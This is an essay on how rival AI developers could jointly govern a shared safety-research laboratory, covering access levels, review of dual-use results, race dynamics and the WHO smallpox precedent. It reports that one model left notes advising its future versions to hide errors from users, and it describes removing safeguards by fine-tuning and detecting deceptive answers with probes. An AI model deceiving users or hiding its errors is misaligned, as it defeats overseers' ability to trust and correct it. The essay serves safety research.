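# Governing Shared AI Safety-Research Facilities Whose Members Build Dual-Use AI

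## What a shared safety-research facility is

A shared safety-research facility would be a laboratory that several frontier AI developers, or developers and states, run jointly to study the safety of their models, while each developer continues to build its own. Safety research studies how to make AI systems behave as their builders intend and how to keep people from misusing them. Much of what it needs to examine belongs to a few frontier developers, the competing companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Their models are dual-use, meaning they can serve both beneficial and harmful or military ends. For example, a model that can find and repair a flaw in a hospital's software can also find the flaw for an attacker.

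A shared safety-research facility is a laboratory that meets three conditions. Two or more parties govern it, so no single company or government decides what it studies. It has its own research staff and computing, so it can run an experiment from start to finish. Its members supply the materials it studies from dual-use programmes that they keep. This third condition causes most of the difficulty. Because the members do not merge their programmes, they remain rivals with secrets to protect, and a rival or a thief could use almost anything they bring to the facility.

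Six kinds of material matter:

- Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and researchers need them to run the model freely, alter it and look inside it.
- Activations are the intermediate values a model computes while it processes an input, and they let researchers check whether what happens inside the model fits the answer that comes out.
- Training records include datasets, the rewards that steered the training and saved intermediate versions of the model (checkpoints), from which researchers can work out when a bad habit appeared and what encouraged it.
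- Hazardous test questions, on growing a pathogen or breaking into a network for instance, measure whether a model could help somebody do serious harm.
- Incident records describe what a model did when it broke out of its limits or deceived its users, and give researchers real failures to study beside the staged ones.
- Computing time pays for everything else, since large models are expensive to run and an experiment needs many runs.

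Developers have begun to open parts of this list to outsiders. In November 2026 OpenAI announced agreements with four independent assessors, who can receive checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, Apollo Research, will also see the results of training runs, along with the rewards and the model's available reasoning traces, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch story. But these contracts are between one developer and its assessors, and no other developer has a say in them or contributes a model.

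A shared facility would let researchers test whether a safety method works on models from several developers or only on those of the developer that invented it. Suppose developers A, B and C each bring an unreleased model to a joint laboratory, whose staff want to know whether a method that reads activations can detect deceptive answers. The staff ask each model questions it can demonstrably answer correctly, in situations where an instruction or a reward pushes it towards a false answer, and record its activations. They use some of the recordings to train a small classifier, known as a probe, to separate honest answers from deceptive ones. On the remaining recordings, they count the deceptive answers the probe misses and the honest answers it wrongly flags. They can't simply reuse the probe from A's model on B's, because the two models arrange their internal values differently, so they repeat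 the whole procedure on each model.

### Neighbouring institutions

Several existing or planned bodies resemble a shared safety-research facility but do different work. A standards body, for example, writes rules and can leave laboratory work to others. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), whose main task would be to set benchmarks for the three companies' public safety promises, according to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026). In September 2026 the companies were still considering whether SAFA should test models itself. Even if it does, checking a model against a benchmark is a narrower job than finding out why the model fails it.

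A government testing institute, such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has researchers but answers to one government. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe AISI and its early American and Japanese counterparts as technical bodies within government that have no regulatory powers and work mainly on evaluations (tests of what a model can do and how it behaves). Some of these institutes also do basic safety research, so their work can overlap with that of a shared facility. They differ from a shared facility in who governs them, since a developer that lends AISI a model does not become one of its governors.

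The clearest example of a pooled grant fund comes from medicine. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several universities, cites Gavi, the Vaccine Alliance. Gavi is a public-private partnership that funds innovation and negotiates bulk contracts with drug companies for vaccination programmes in poorer countries. A similar fund could pay for a great deal of safety research, but grantees would still have to get access to the models on their own, and money does not easily buy that access.

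In an information-sharing forum, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, companies exchange knowledge but keep their models and experiments in-house. A and B could tell each other there that their probes work, but neither could check the other's claim.

The last neighbouring kind of institution is a joint project to build AI. Marchandon reported in *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* that CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the French company Mistral agreed in October 2026 to develop a model trained on billions of simulated particle collisions. The partners are pooling data, though for physics and not at the frontier of general-purpose AI. Their project will produce a model, whereas a safety facility produces findings about models that its members have built elsewhere. One institution could do both. Ho and colleagues also discuss a "Frontier AI Collaborative", an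 international partnership that would acquire or develop advanced AI and distribute it, and they expect that it would do safety research too. It would still be a different institution by the definition used here, because its members would build AI together as well as study it.

The nearest real case is the AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent non-profit organisation that the British government announced on 24 October 2026 with £100 million of public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits along with access to its most capable relevant models, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Two rival developers have therefore committed large resources to one outside laboratory. The announcement mentions a scientific advisory committee with members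 from academia, industry and charities, but it gives the companies no stated role in governing the lab. The lab will also use AI models to detect outbreaks and speed up vaccines, whereas a safety facility would study the models themselves. A company can let a lab use its models without letting anyone examine how they work inside.

A search of the news up to 4 December 2026 found no laboratory that meets all three conditions. That is weaker than showing that there is none, since companies could run a small joint laboratory without announcing it. Still, the autumn of 2026 brought a run of joint initiatives on AI safety, and the reports on them describe other things:

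- About 400 scientists asked in October for an international body to set containment standards and keep a register of incidents, according to Report's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* (2026).
- Six governments and ten companies signed a "Paris call" in November with pledges on independent testing, early warnings and common technical standards, as told in BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.
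- Companies that had signed a White House accord on AI agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.
- On 4 December King Charles III launched a set of accountability principles before executives from six large technology companies, an event covered in The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

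### The case for sharing

The economic argument starts from the idea of a public good, which nobody can be stopped from using and which one party can use without leaving less for others. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, distinguish it from three other kinds of good. An oil reserve is a private good, because its owner can keep others out and every barrel burnt is gone. Ocean fish stocks are a common good, open to all but exhaustible. An academic journal is a club good, which any number of people can read if they subscribe. A stable climate is a public good, and published safety knowledge resembles one. The company that produces the knowledge bears the cost, while everybody benefits, including competitors who waited. Blomquist and colleagues infer that markets may supply too little safety knowledge.

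Suppose that developing and testing the deception detector costs 72 units, and that a working detector is worth 40 to each of the three developers. A company that pays for it alone loses 32, so none does. If all three split the bill, each pays 24 and comes out 16 ahead. If C stays out, A and B pay 36 each and come out 4 ahead, while C gains the full 40 by reading the published results for free. Each company would therefore rather let the other two pay, but if two stay out, the project collapses because the third would lose money by continuing alone.

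A facility can respond by giving members something that outsiders cannot have. But if it reserves its findings for members, it turns a public good into a club good and weakens the reason for having a facility. Following CERN's approach, Ho and colleagues suggest publishing the findings that bear on safety and letting members own or cheaply license any other commercially valuable inventions. How much this would attract developers depends on whether safety research produces by-products worth owning.

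The argument may not hold when one actor has so much at stake that it will supply the public good regardless of what others contribute, a situation economists call a "privileged group." Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility for great powers, and it may also apply to a very large company. If the detector were worth 80 to A, A would pay the 72 and accept the free riders. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect too little safety research, but the size of the shortfall is an empirical question. A shared laboratory is also only one possible remedy, since a grant fund, a tax or a subsidy could correct underinvestment too.

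A shared laboratory has an advantage over a fund because experiments on frontier models take engineers and a great deal of computing, which few researchers outside the companies have. OpenAI's £100 million in credits for the British biosecurity lab gives an idea of the sums involved. This advantage matters most to academics and smaller developers. A company that already owns large data centres gains less from pooled computing, though it avoids repeating its rivals' work.

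The need for results that hold across different developers' models seems the stronger reason, because money alone cannot meet it. If B reports that its probe catches nine lies in ten, the figure applies to B's model, B's test questions and B's definition of a lie. A and C may have trained their models in ways that leave no such trace in the activations. To find out, somebody has to run the same protocol, with the same questions and scoring, and have access to the internals of all three models. OpenAI's outside assessors cannot do this. Apollo's access, for example, covers agreed claims about specific OpenAI models during set periods, so its findings will be limited to OpenAI.

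### The AI Safety Project

In 2023, Ho and colleagues gave one of the fuller early sketches of such a laboratory, which they called the "AI Safety Project". They modelled it on CERN and on ITER, the international fusion experiment. It would have substantial computing and engineering capacity, obtain models through agreements with the leading developers, and recruit leading experts to work together on making advanced AI reliable and harder to misuse. They see no need for it to belong to governments, as CERN and ITER do, because much of the expertise is in companies and civil society.

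The case for the Safety Project is that safety research would go faster with more scale and resources and better coordination. An internationally respected project could attract researchers who would otherwise work on something else, and people working in one place would share results sooner. Because views of AI risk differ around the world, under the proposal the project would probably start with a small group made up of the American and British governments, leading AI companies and civil society groups. Membership would have to widen later if developers everywhere were to accept the findings. The proposal clearly includes staff, computing and outside models, but it gives little detail about who would govern the project, beyond calling for exceptional leaders and good structures. Whether the project would meet the condition of joint governance therefore depends on choices the proposal leaves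 open.

They acknowledged two difficulties and were undecided on whether the Project would be the most effective way to pursue its goal. One difficulty is the diversion of talent. Safety researchers may do their best work close to the teams that build the models, where they can see how a system was developed, and each researcher who leaves for a joint laboratory leaves a company with one fewer person who might warn it of problems. The dual appointments and advisory roles they proposed would reduce this problem, but a person with two employers would have to keep each one's secrets from the other.

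The other difficulty is access to models. Ho and colleagues list three ways a developer could lose its model to a participant: copying the weights, training an imitation on the model's outputs, or learning enough about the architecture and training process to build another. Any of these harms the developer's business and, if the model is dangerous, may also give more people dangerous abilities. To reduce these risks, they propose restricting membership, compartmentalizing sensitive information, controlling how participants access models, and conducting internal reviews. They add that research into a model's inner workings requires access to weights and architecture but may not require the newest and most sensitive models.

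If older models are enough for safety research, a shared facility would be much easier to set up. They probably are enough for inventing methods, since a team can develop a probe on an older model, but it is less clear that they are enough for finding out whether a method still works on new ones. According to UA.News, OpenAI found that one of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol, began during training to leave notes advising its future versions to hide errors from users. Researchers confined to older models could not have studied that behaviour while it was developing. Testing a detector only on models that lie clumsily may also give a developer little evidence that it would catch a more skilled liar.

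### What A, B and C would gain and lose

The three developers have different interests in the laboratory. Suppose A has the most capable model. A would gain outside evidence that its safeguards work, which customers and governments may value more than A's own word. But A also has the most to lose, because its weights are worth more to a thief than B's or C's, and even a description of how its activations are laid out could help a competitor guess its architecture.

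B, which invented the detection method, could learn whether it works on models other than B's own, which B cannot find out alone. In exchange, B gives its rivals a technique that took its researchers years to develop, and some of those researchers have to spend time explaining it.

C is smaller and some way behind. It would get a safety tool that it could not have afforded, and its staff would work beside people from stronger teams, which is what worries A. C's risk is that the probe might work on A's and B's models but fail on its own. That would be the most useful outcome for the research, because it would show where the method stops working. But two competitors would then know, weeks before the planned release, that C's model can deceive without the probe detecting it, so C will want to agree beforehand on who else may be told.

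## When safety research also makes AI more capable

C's rivals could learn about one weak model from the joint laboratory. A larger worry is that the laboratory's research would leave the world with more dangerous AI than before, which could happen in three ways.

Safety research may produce results that improve models in general. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF helps make a model do what its users want, and it also makes the model perform better. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, call such side effects "capability externalities". If a shared facility published a comparable method, every developer could use it, including those that do no safety work.

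Safety research that makes AI more capable may help one member more than another. To find out whether a model could help somebody build a weapon, testers have to get the best possible performance out of it, which they call elicitation. Telling a model to "think step by step" was once a new elicitation technique that greatly improved results on many tasks, and some reasoning models now have it in their standing instructions. If A's testers bring an unpublished technique like this to the laboratory, C learns how to make its own model stronger, while A gains nothing because it already uses the technique.

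Members may also learn from the work how advanced their rivals' models are. Suppose the laboratory sets the models of members A, B and C the same hundred hacking tasks, and A's model solves 81, B's 78 and C's 40. A now knows that B is close behind and may cut its safety testing short to release first, even though no model has improved and nobody has learned a technique.

### The argument against sharing

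These dangers support an argument that rivals should not share safety research at all. Its premise is that safety research makes models more capable. Some of it does, as RLHF shows, but a method for certifying how much computing a training run used does not. The deception probe falls between the two. Reading a model's activations does not make the model more capable, but a developer that can catch false answers has a more dependable product and may release a model it would otherwise have kept back.

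The argument also assumes that the extra capability would not have arrived anyway. Competing developers already have strong reasons to improve their models, so the facility might only make a discovery happen sooner. Bucknall and colleagues make a similar point about shared research software, which may add little because so much of it already exists. This objection is weaker if the discovery arrives before anyone has a defence against its misuse, since even a few months could then matter.

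A further premise is that a rival's gain is one's own loss, which is often true of market share and military advantage but not of preventing accidents. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent an unauthorised nuclear detonation. As Bucknall and colleagues recount, both sides stood to gain from avoiding accidental escalation, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without giving away weapons secrets. Sharing a deception detector would also benefit both sides, because A suffers too if C's model causes a disaster. It is less clear that a detector can be shared without giving away secrets, because nobody can show how it works on a model without revealing something about the model.

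Finally, the argument holds only if nobody can separate the harmless research from the hazardous in advance. If reviewers could do so even moderately well, rivals could share the harmless part, and the case against all sharing would fail.

If the premises about added capability are true, they count against doing the research at all, whether alone or jointly. Bucknall and colleagues accept this for some projects, depending on how much risk an actor will tolerate. The specific objection to sharing therefore depends on what a rival would gain and whether reviewers can sort the work. It is strongest between military rivals, where government limits on foreign access may decide the matter before any reviewer sees a proposal.

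### Which research rivals could share

Bucknall and colleagues name four risks of cooperation between states, with the United States and China as their main case. Two are the general and the one-sided gains in capability described above. The other two are that cooperation may expose secrets outside AI and may give a partner the chance to do harm directly. For example, a joint study of how AI could help hackers attack a country's digital infrastructure may require detailed knowledge of that infrastructure, and a partner who helps write shared software could hide a backdoor in it.

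They examine four areas of research in which people have proposed cooperation or already begun it. Verification means technical ways to check claims about an AI system, such as where a data centre is and what chips it holds. Protocols are written procedures and standards. Infrastructure covers shared computing and research software, and evaluation covers methods for testing models. The table summarises their reasoning.

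| Area | Improves AI generally | Helps one rival more | Exposes other secrets | Allows direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Unlikely, though some methods could uncover unknown properties of a model | Avoidable if the parties check only claims they all know | Possible: inspectors may learn about hardware and security | A partner could hide a backdoor in the checking tool |
| Protocols | Unlikely if they write down established practice | Minimal where knowledge is common | Avoidable by choice of topic | Little, though a party may bend a standard to its own interest |
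| Infrastructure | Possible, since tools for safety research also serve other research | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Depends on whether it builds on national systems | Considerable: misuse of computing, tampering |
| Evaluation | Unlikely directly, though developers may chase a hard test | Possible through elicitation tricks, or a test that serves as a target | Likely for cyberattack tests, unlikely for bias tests | Small for shared test sets, larger when partners get access to models |

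Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation on verification and protocols poses fewer difficulties than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluation, though they do not advise against either of the latter. They support these judgements with reasoning and examples but do not measure how much capability any project would add. They also do not assess how much good cooperation would do in each area, which matters because an area can be safe to share simply because little happens in it.

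Protocols look safe largely because they record what every party already knows, and developers can agree on them without a laboratory. The deception experiment falls outside the four areas but most resembles evaluation, since it requires access to the members' models. It also needs shared computing. Much of the work that justifies building a facility is therefore in the harder areas. Verification is a partial exception because it takes engineering, and the parties are more likely to trust a checking tool that they built together. To make a hidden backdoor less likely, Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

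Even in the harder areas, some work carries less risk. A facility could start by testing the systems that monitor a model instead of the model itself, or by studying what makes any test reliable. Bucknall and colleagues also suggest that an international computing cluster could try verification tools on its own machines. This would help the partners trust the cluster while they learned whether the tools work.

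For three companies in the same country, the risk to national secrets is smaller, but one member could still gain more than another.

### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the risk

The four risks do not include members learning how far their rivals have got. Bucknall and colleagues even find such knowledge somewhat reassuring, because a party using shared infrastructure could more easily notice a rival's advance towards a decisive capability. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, reached a less reassuring result with a mathematical model of a race to build the first very powerful AI.

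In their model, *n* teams compete. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *µ* with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works. Capability mostly decides the race when *µ* is large, but when *µ* is small, a weak team can overtake a strong one by taking fewer precautions.

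A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own, under three assumptions about what the teams know.

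Take A, B and C as the three teams, with *e* = 1 and *µ* = 2. Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and a win is worth *s* × *e* more to it than a rival's win. But it would have won anyway in one case out of *n*, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. Gain and loss balance when *se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives

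*s* = *µ*/(*en*) = 2/(1 × 3) = 2/3.

The chance of disaster is therefore one in three.

If each team knows only its own capability *x*, the equilibrium safety level is *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), which is *x*/3 here. The strongest team wins, and the strongest of three has an average capability of 1.5. Its average safety level is therefore 0.5, and the chance of disaster rises to one in two.

When everyone knows everything, only the leader's margin over the runner-up matters. Suppose A leads B by 0.4 and chooses a safety level of 0.7. B can win with any safety level just below 0.3, and it prefers a nearly 30% chance of success to the zero it gets if A succeeds. To remove B's reason to compete, A must lower its safety level to 0.4, where B could win only by taking no precautions at all. A's safety level thus equals its lead divided by *e*. Averaged over all possible leads, the chance of disaster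 is 17/32, about 53%.

The same formulas give the following chances of disaster for three developers under other assumptions:

| Enmity *e* | Weight of capability *µ* | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 25% | 32% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 67% | 81% | 75% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 11% | 32% |

In this model, the risk is always lowest when developers know nobody's capability, including their own. But real developers test their own systems and so already know roughly what those systems can do. The relevant comparison for them is between the column in which each knows only its own capability and the column in which everyone knows everyone's. Moving from the first to the second raises the risk by only three percentage points in the worked case, and lowers it where enmity is low and cutting corners brings a large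 advantage, as in the third row.

A shared facility would change other assumptions too. Armstrong and colleagues expect trust and joint projects to reduce enmity. If enmity fell from 1 to 0.5 and all capabilities became known, the risk would drop from 50% to 32%. They also favour mergers between teams, because fewer competitors usually means less danger. A safety facility would leave *n* at three, because its members keep their own programmes.

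The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. A facility would most directly try to change this assumption. If research reduced the loss of speed to a fraction *k*, teams would compete on *c* − *ks*, which ranks them exactly as *c*/*k* − *s* does. Reducing the loss is therefore equivalent to increasing *µ*, and halving it moves the worked case from the first row to the last. Even reducing it by a tenth would bring the risk under full knowledge to just below 50%, enough to cancel the harm from rivals learning about each other. Armstrong and colleagues did not make this calculation, but it follows from their formulas.

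Capability gains that go to only one developer also affect the race. If a joint project raises B's capability by 0.1 and leaves A's unchanged, A's lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 70%. If the project raises every developer's capability equally, the lead and the risk stay the same. More capable AI systems may do more damage, but the race model leaves this out because it assumes that all disasters are equally bad. It also assumes a single race with one winner, whereas developers release a series of systems and can change their precautions each time. The percentages illustrate the incentives and are not estimates for actual companies.

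### Measuring the side effects

A facility would have to find out how much capability its own research adds, and safety benchmarks can mislead it. *Safetywashing* (2024) analyzed safety benchmarks across dozens of models and found that scores on many of them correlated highly with general capability and training compute. For example, if five models are ranked by general ability and by score on a deception test, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the top two models, the rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 means identical rankings. A developer could improve its score on a benchmark that tracks capability this closely just by training a bigger model, and present the result as progress on safety.

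The finding dates from 2024, and both models and tests have changed a great deal since, so it is a reason for caution about today's benchmarks but doesn't measure them. It shows that more capable models tend to score better on safety tests. The rivals' argument against sharing depends on a different claim, that safety research makes models more capable.

Testing the same model before and after safety training would come closer to an answer. Suppose the laboratory trains C's model with a new method against deception. False answers fall from 20% to 8%, and the model's score on a general test rises from 70 to 71. Almost all the benefit is in safety. If the general score had risen to 80, the laboratory would have found a way to make models more capable, regardless of its intent. Repeating the comparison on A's and B's models would show whether one member gains more than the others.

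Few researchers outside a shared facility could run this comparison on several unreleased models. But members could learn from the test scores how capable their rivals' models are, so the staff should report only the changes in scores. The comparison also misses later gains, because a member's engineers may take an idea back to their own company and get much more out of it a year later.

### Reviewing projects and results

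A facility could review each project before it starts and again before the results leave the research team. At the start, reviewers would ask whether the project needs hazardous material or could use a weaker substitute. They would also consider whether success would improve models in general, whether one member would pick up a technique that others already have, and what the joint results would reveal about each member's progress. They could then approve, change or refuse the project.

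A project to certify how much computing power a training run used would probably pass review without changes. Reviewers might approve the deception probe on condition that each developer sees error rates only for its own model and the published paper gives the range across all three. They might restrict a project on new elicitation techniques for hacking tests to a few of the facility's own staff, or reject it if existing techniques already reveal enough of the models' hacking ability.

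The second check is necessary because research produces unexpected results. While building the probe, the team might discover that adjusting the same activations makes a model lie more convincingly. Reviewers could let the team publish everything, publish the finding without the method, tell only the members, or keep it among the staff.

Ordinary publication review focuses on the risk from strangers who might read a paper. In a shared facility, the members are also a main concern, since one member may worry more about another than about the public. Results must therefore be checked before the facility's staff share them with the developers, because by the time of publication the members would already have seen them. This means that scientists on loan from a member could not freely report back to their employer.

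Reviewers can also do harm by withholding too much. If they withhold a probe that detects deceptive models, a developer outside the facility may release a model that the probe would have caught. Reviewers could also use the power to withhold hazardous results to suppress embarrassing ones, so the facility's publication rules would have to distinguish between the two.

### Two smallpox repositories and one committee

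The World Health Organization (WHO) has long experience with a check of the first kind. *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science* (Tucker and Okutani, 2004) treats the WHO's oversight of smallpox research as a case of governing dual-use science. Only two laboratories may hold the live virus (variola), one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state research centre near Novosibirsk. Two rival powers let an outside body review hazardous work that each does in its own laboratory rather than a shared one.

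That body is a WHO committee that began work in 1999 and has members from every WHO region. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, it oversees all research with live virus, safety inspections of both centres, the sequencing of virus samples and the distribution of viral DNA to other researchers. The two centres propose studies, and the committee votes each year on all work with live virus, according to Hutson's *Report on work with live variola virus*, presented to the US National Academies on CDC's behalf. Her slides also mention compelling earlier results with related viruses, apparently as something a proposal to use variola should already have. An AI facility could likewise ask for results on an older or weaker model first.

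The committee can support a goal while limiting the use of dangerous material to reach it. At its November 2024 meeting, it recommended that both centres develop more antiviral drugs against smallpox. It also wanted work on rapid diagnostic tests to continue, but with as little live virus as possible, according to a WHO progress report.

Other proposals have gone less smoothly. At one meeting, the committee recommended letting the two centres insert a gene for a glowing protein into the smallpox virus, so researchers could see more quickly whether a drug stops it. According to California Healthline's *WHO Committee Recommends Allowing Genetic Manipulation of Smallpox Virus*, this is a standard way to screen drugs and would not have made the virus more virulent. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that the committee also proposed letting laboratories around the world work with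 fragments of up to a fifth of the viral genome. Both proposals still needed WHO's approval.

The People's Health Movement, a campaign network that wants the stocks destroyed, says the committee's approval for genetic engineering experiments did not stand after a debate that reached the World Health Assembly, where WHO's member countries meet. The network says WHO then made the committee more transparent and improved its regional balance. This account comes from one side of the dispute, but it suggests that countries may not accept a technical judgement of low risk when they bear the risk and had little part in the judgement. Outsiders could object in the same way if the members of an AI facility reviewed only each other's projects.

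WHO's description of the committee's duties does not mention reviewing papers before publication, so smallpox offers little evidence on the second check. Yet research results may matter as much as the stored virus. According to WHO, the research programme for 2020–2023 was to have CDC sequence the genomes of 40 virus samples and VECTOR 50 more. In 2021, also according to WHO, the committee noted that a laboratory had rebuilt the virus behind COVID-19 from its published genome before the laboratory's country reported a first case. The committee cited this as a benefit for developing countermeasures, but it also means that a guarded stock is no longer the only possible source of a virus. Similarly, a published training method could let an outsider build a dangerous model without access to the facility's copy.

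The smallpox review would also be too slow for AI. The committee meets about once a year, and a developer can release several models in that time. According to WHO, all the approved proposals for work with live virus in 2013–2014 were requests to extend existing work, which a yearly meeting can handle. An AI facility would need reviewers who can decide within days or weeks.

The arrangement has not settled its largest question, which is whether to keep the smallpox virus at all. According to WHO, its member countries decided in 1996 that the stocks should be destroyed in June 1999. In 1999 they postponed the destruction to allow more research. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) then authorised "further, temporary, retention". The United States and Russia wanted to keep the virus while other countries wanted to destroy it, and Dawn reported that this led to a stormy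 session. According to the People's Health Movement, a 2011 report by WHO's public health experts found no compelling reason to keep the virus, but in 2024 the Assembly endorsed retention again, on the committee's advice. The next review is due by 2029.

The committee can decide which experiments go ahead, but the programme has repeatedly continued past the deadlines set for ending it. A facility that trains a deceptive model for study, or assembles a set of questions about pathogens, will face the same temptation to keep the model or the questions for one more project. A deletion date will help only if someone other than the facility can enforce it.

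WHO's inspections of smallpox laboratories have proved fairly durable, but they have not kept to schedule. WHO's mandate calls for one every two years, yet its *Biosafety inspection reports* lists none at VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023. On 22 January 2026, the United States announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO (CDC, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal*, 2026). A letter from Senator Kaine's office warned that leaving would raise biosafety and biosecurity risks, because WHO controls smallpox research and governs the inspections.

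Three months later, WHO's inspectors nevertheless spent five days at CDC's smallpox laboratories. They found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan to follow up on other improvements, according to WHO (2026). The visit shows that CDC still admits inspectors from an organisation its government has left, but not whether CDC will still accept a decision by the committee to turn down one of its experiments.

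## What researchers need to see and what developers risk by showing it

An approved experiment can go ahead only if members supply the material it needs. This could range from a login for querying a model to a full copy of the model and its training records. More access lets researchers answer harder questions, but it also gives a rival or a thief more to take.

### Six levels of access

AI testers took their terms for levels of access from software security. A tester with black-box access sends the model inputs and sees only its outputs. A tester with white-box access can also see and change everything inside the model, and grey-box access is anything in between. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" access, which means information about how the developer built and released the system, such as source code, training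 data and internal test results.

Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, is a grey-box or white-box technique. Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, list fine-tuning on a tester's own data as grey-box. Two developers could therefore both promise a facility "grey-box access" when only one of them allows fine-tuning. An agreement would do better to name the operations it allows. The table does this for six levels of access, drawing on both papers.

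| Access | Research it permits | What it rules out | What the developer could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying | Test questions, staged scenarios, hand-written attacks | Finding the cause of a behaviour, or good evidence that a hidden fault is absent | Enough outputs to train an imitation; harmful answers if the filters are off |
| Output probabilities | Measuring rare answers directly; guiding automated attacks | Seeing what happens inside the model before it answers | Facts about the model's size and architecture |
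| Fine-tuning | Checking for dormant skills and for safeguards that a little training removes | Finding where in the model a skill sits or how it arose | A version without safeguards, and the data that produced it |
| Activations | Probes for deception; attacks on internal values, if researchers may change them | Tracing a pattern back to the training that caused it | Details of the architecture, and possibly some of the weights |
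| Full weights | All of the above, plus methods that nobody has built an interface for | Tracing a fault to particular data or rewards | The model itself, permanently |
| Training data and records | Tracing faults to their source; judging whether a fix addressed the cause | Observing how the finished model behaves, unless access to the model comes too | The recipe: how the developer chose its data and trained on it |

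The last row is independent of the others, because a developer could let researchers see its training records without lending a model, or do the reverse.

Output probabilities are the likelihoods a model assigns to each possible next piece of text. Suppose A's model almost always answers a certain yes-or-no question correctly but gives the false answer with probability 0.0002. A researcher who sees only the answers must ask about 15,000 times to have a 95% chance of seeing the false one at least once, since 0.9998 to the power of 15,000 is about 0.05, but a researcher who sees the probabilities can read the figure from a single run. Probabilities don't help with questions nobody thought to ask, and they help less with models that reason at length before answering, because the final probability depends on the reasoning and the researcher has to sample many chains of reasoning anyway.

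Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the underlying knowledge may remain. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning, or further training, on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. By fine-tuning the model themselves, testers can find out what someone who stole the weights, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could get from it. But the test creates an unsafe version of the model, which the developer wants to keep out of circulation.

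Developers can disclose their training records in part. Charnock and colleagues describe three grades of disclosure. At the lowest grade, a developer lists the topics it excluded from the training data and the dual-use topics it kept. At the middle grade, it adds what share of the data is dual-use and how much dual-use data its filters missed. At the highest, it describes how it selected and generated the data, and lets evaluators search the datasets under supervision.

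### What the deception experiment needs

The joint experiment by developers A, B and C is in the fourth row. The staff need each model's answers, which they could get by querying, and the corresponding activations, but not the weights.

They do not need all the activations either. Suppose they use 2,000 questions and each exchange runs to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words). A's model has 100 layers, each with 8,000 values per token, so a full record would contain 2,000 × 500 × 100 × 8,000 = 800 billion values. A probe can work from one layer at one point in the answer, which takes 2,000 × 8,000 = 16 million values, one fifty-thousandth as many. Even this smaller record reveals how wide A's layers are, because anyone who has it can count the values for each question.

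Someone has to try many layers to find the one that works best. A's engineers could do the search and hand over only the best layer, but the staff would depend on A's honesty. Or the staff could send their code to A's servers and get back only the number of missed lies and false alarms. They would still have to trust A to run the code on the right model, though protected processors and encrypted computation might ease that problem.

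If the probe fails on C's model, the staff would need more from C. To learn whether the model represents its lies differently, they would have to change its activations and see how its answers change. They might fine-tune the model to see whether it can learn to evade a probe. To learn why it differs from the other models, they would want its training data and rewards. C would face these requests just after learning that its model has an embarrassing weakness, so the members should agree beforehand on what a follow-up can include.

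### Three ways to lose a model

The three losses that Ho and colleagues feared differ in how fast they happen and in what the other side needs in order to benefit from them.

Copied weights do the most damage. Anyone who takes them can run the model, given enough computing power, and remove its safeguards by fine-tuning. The developer cannot withdraw the copy. A facility can avoid most of this risk by leaving the weights on the developer's machines, but Casper and colleagues point out that a ban on sharing weights is neither necessary nor sufficient. A small portion of the weights reveals little, while some combinations of internal values could let someone reconstruct the rest. They suggest that developers should be able to object to a particular request and have someone adjudicate the dispute.

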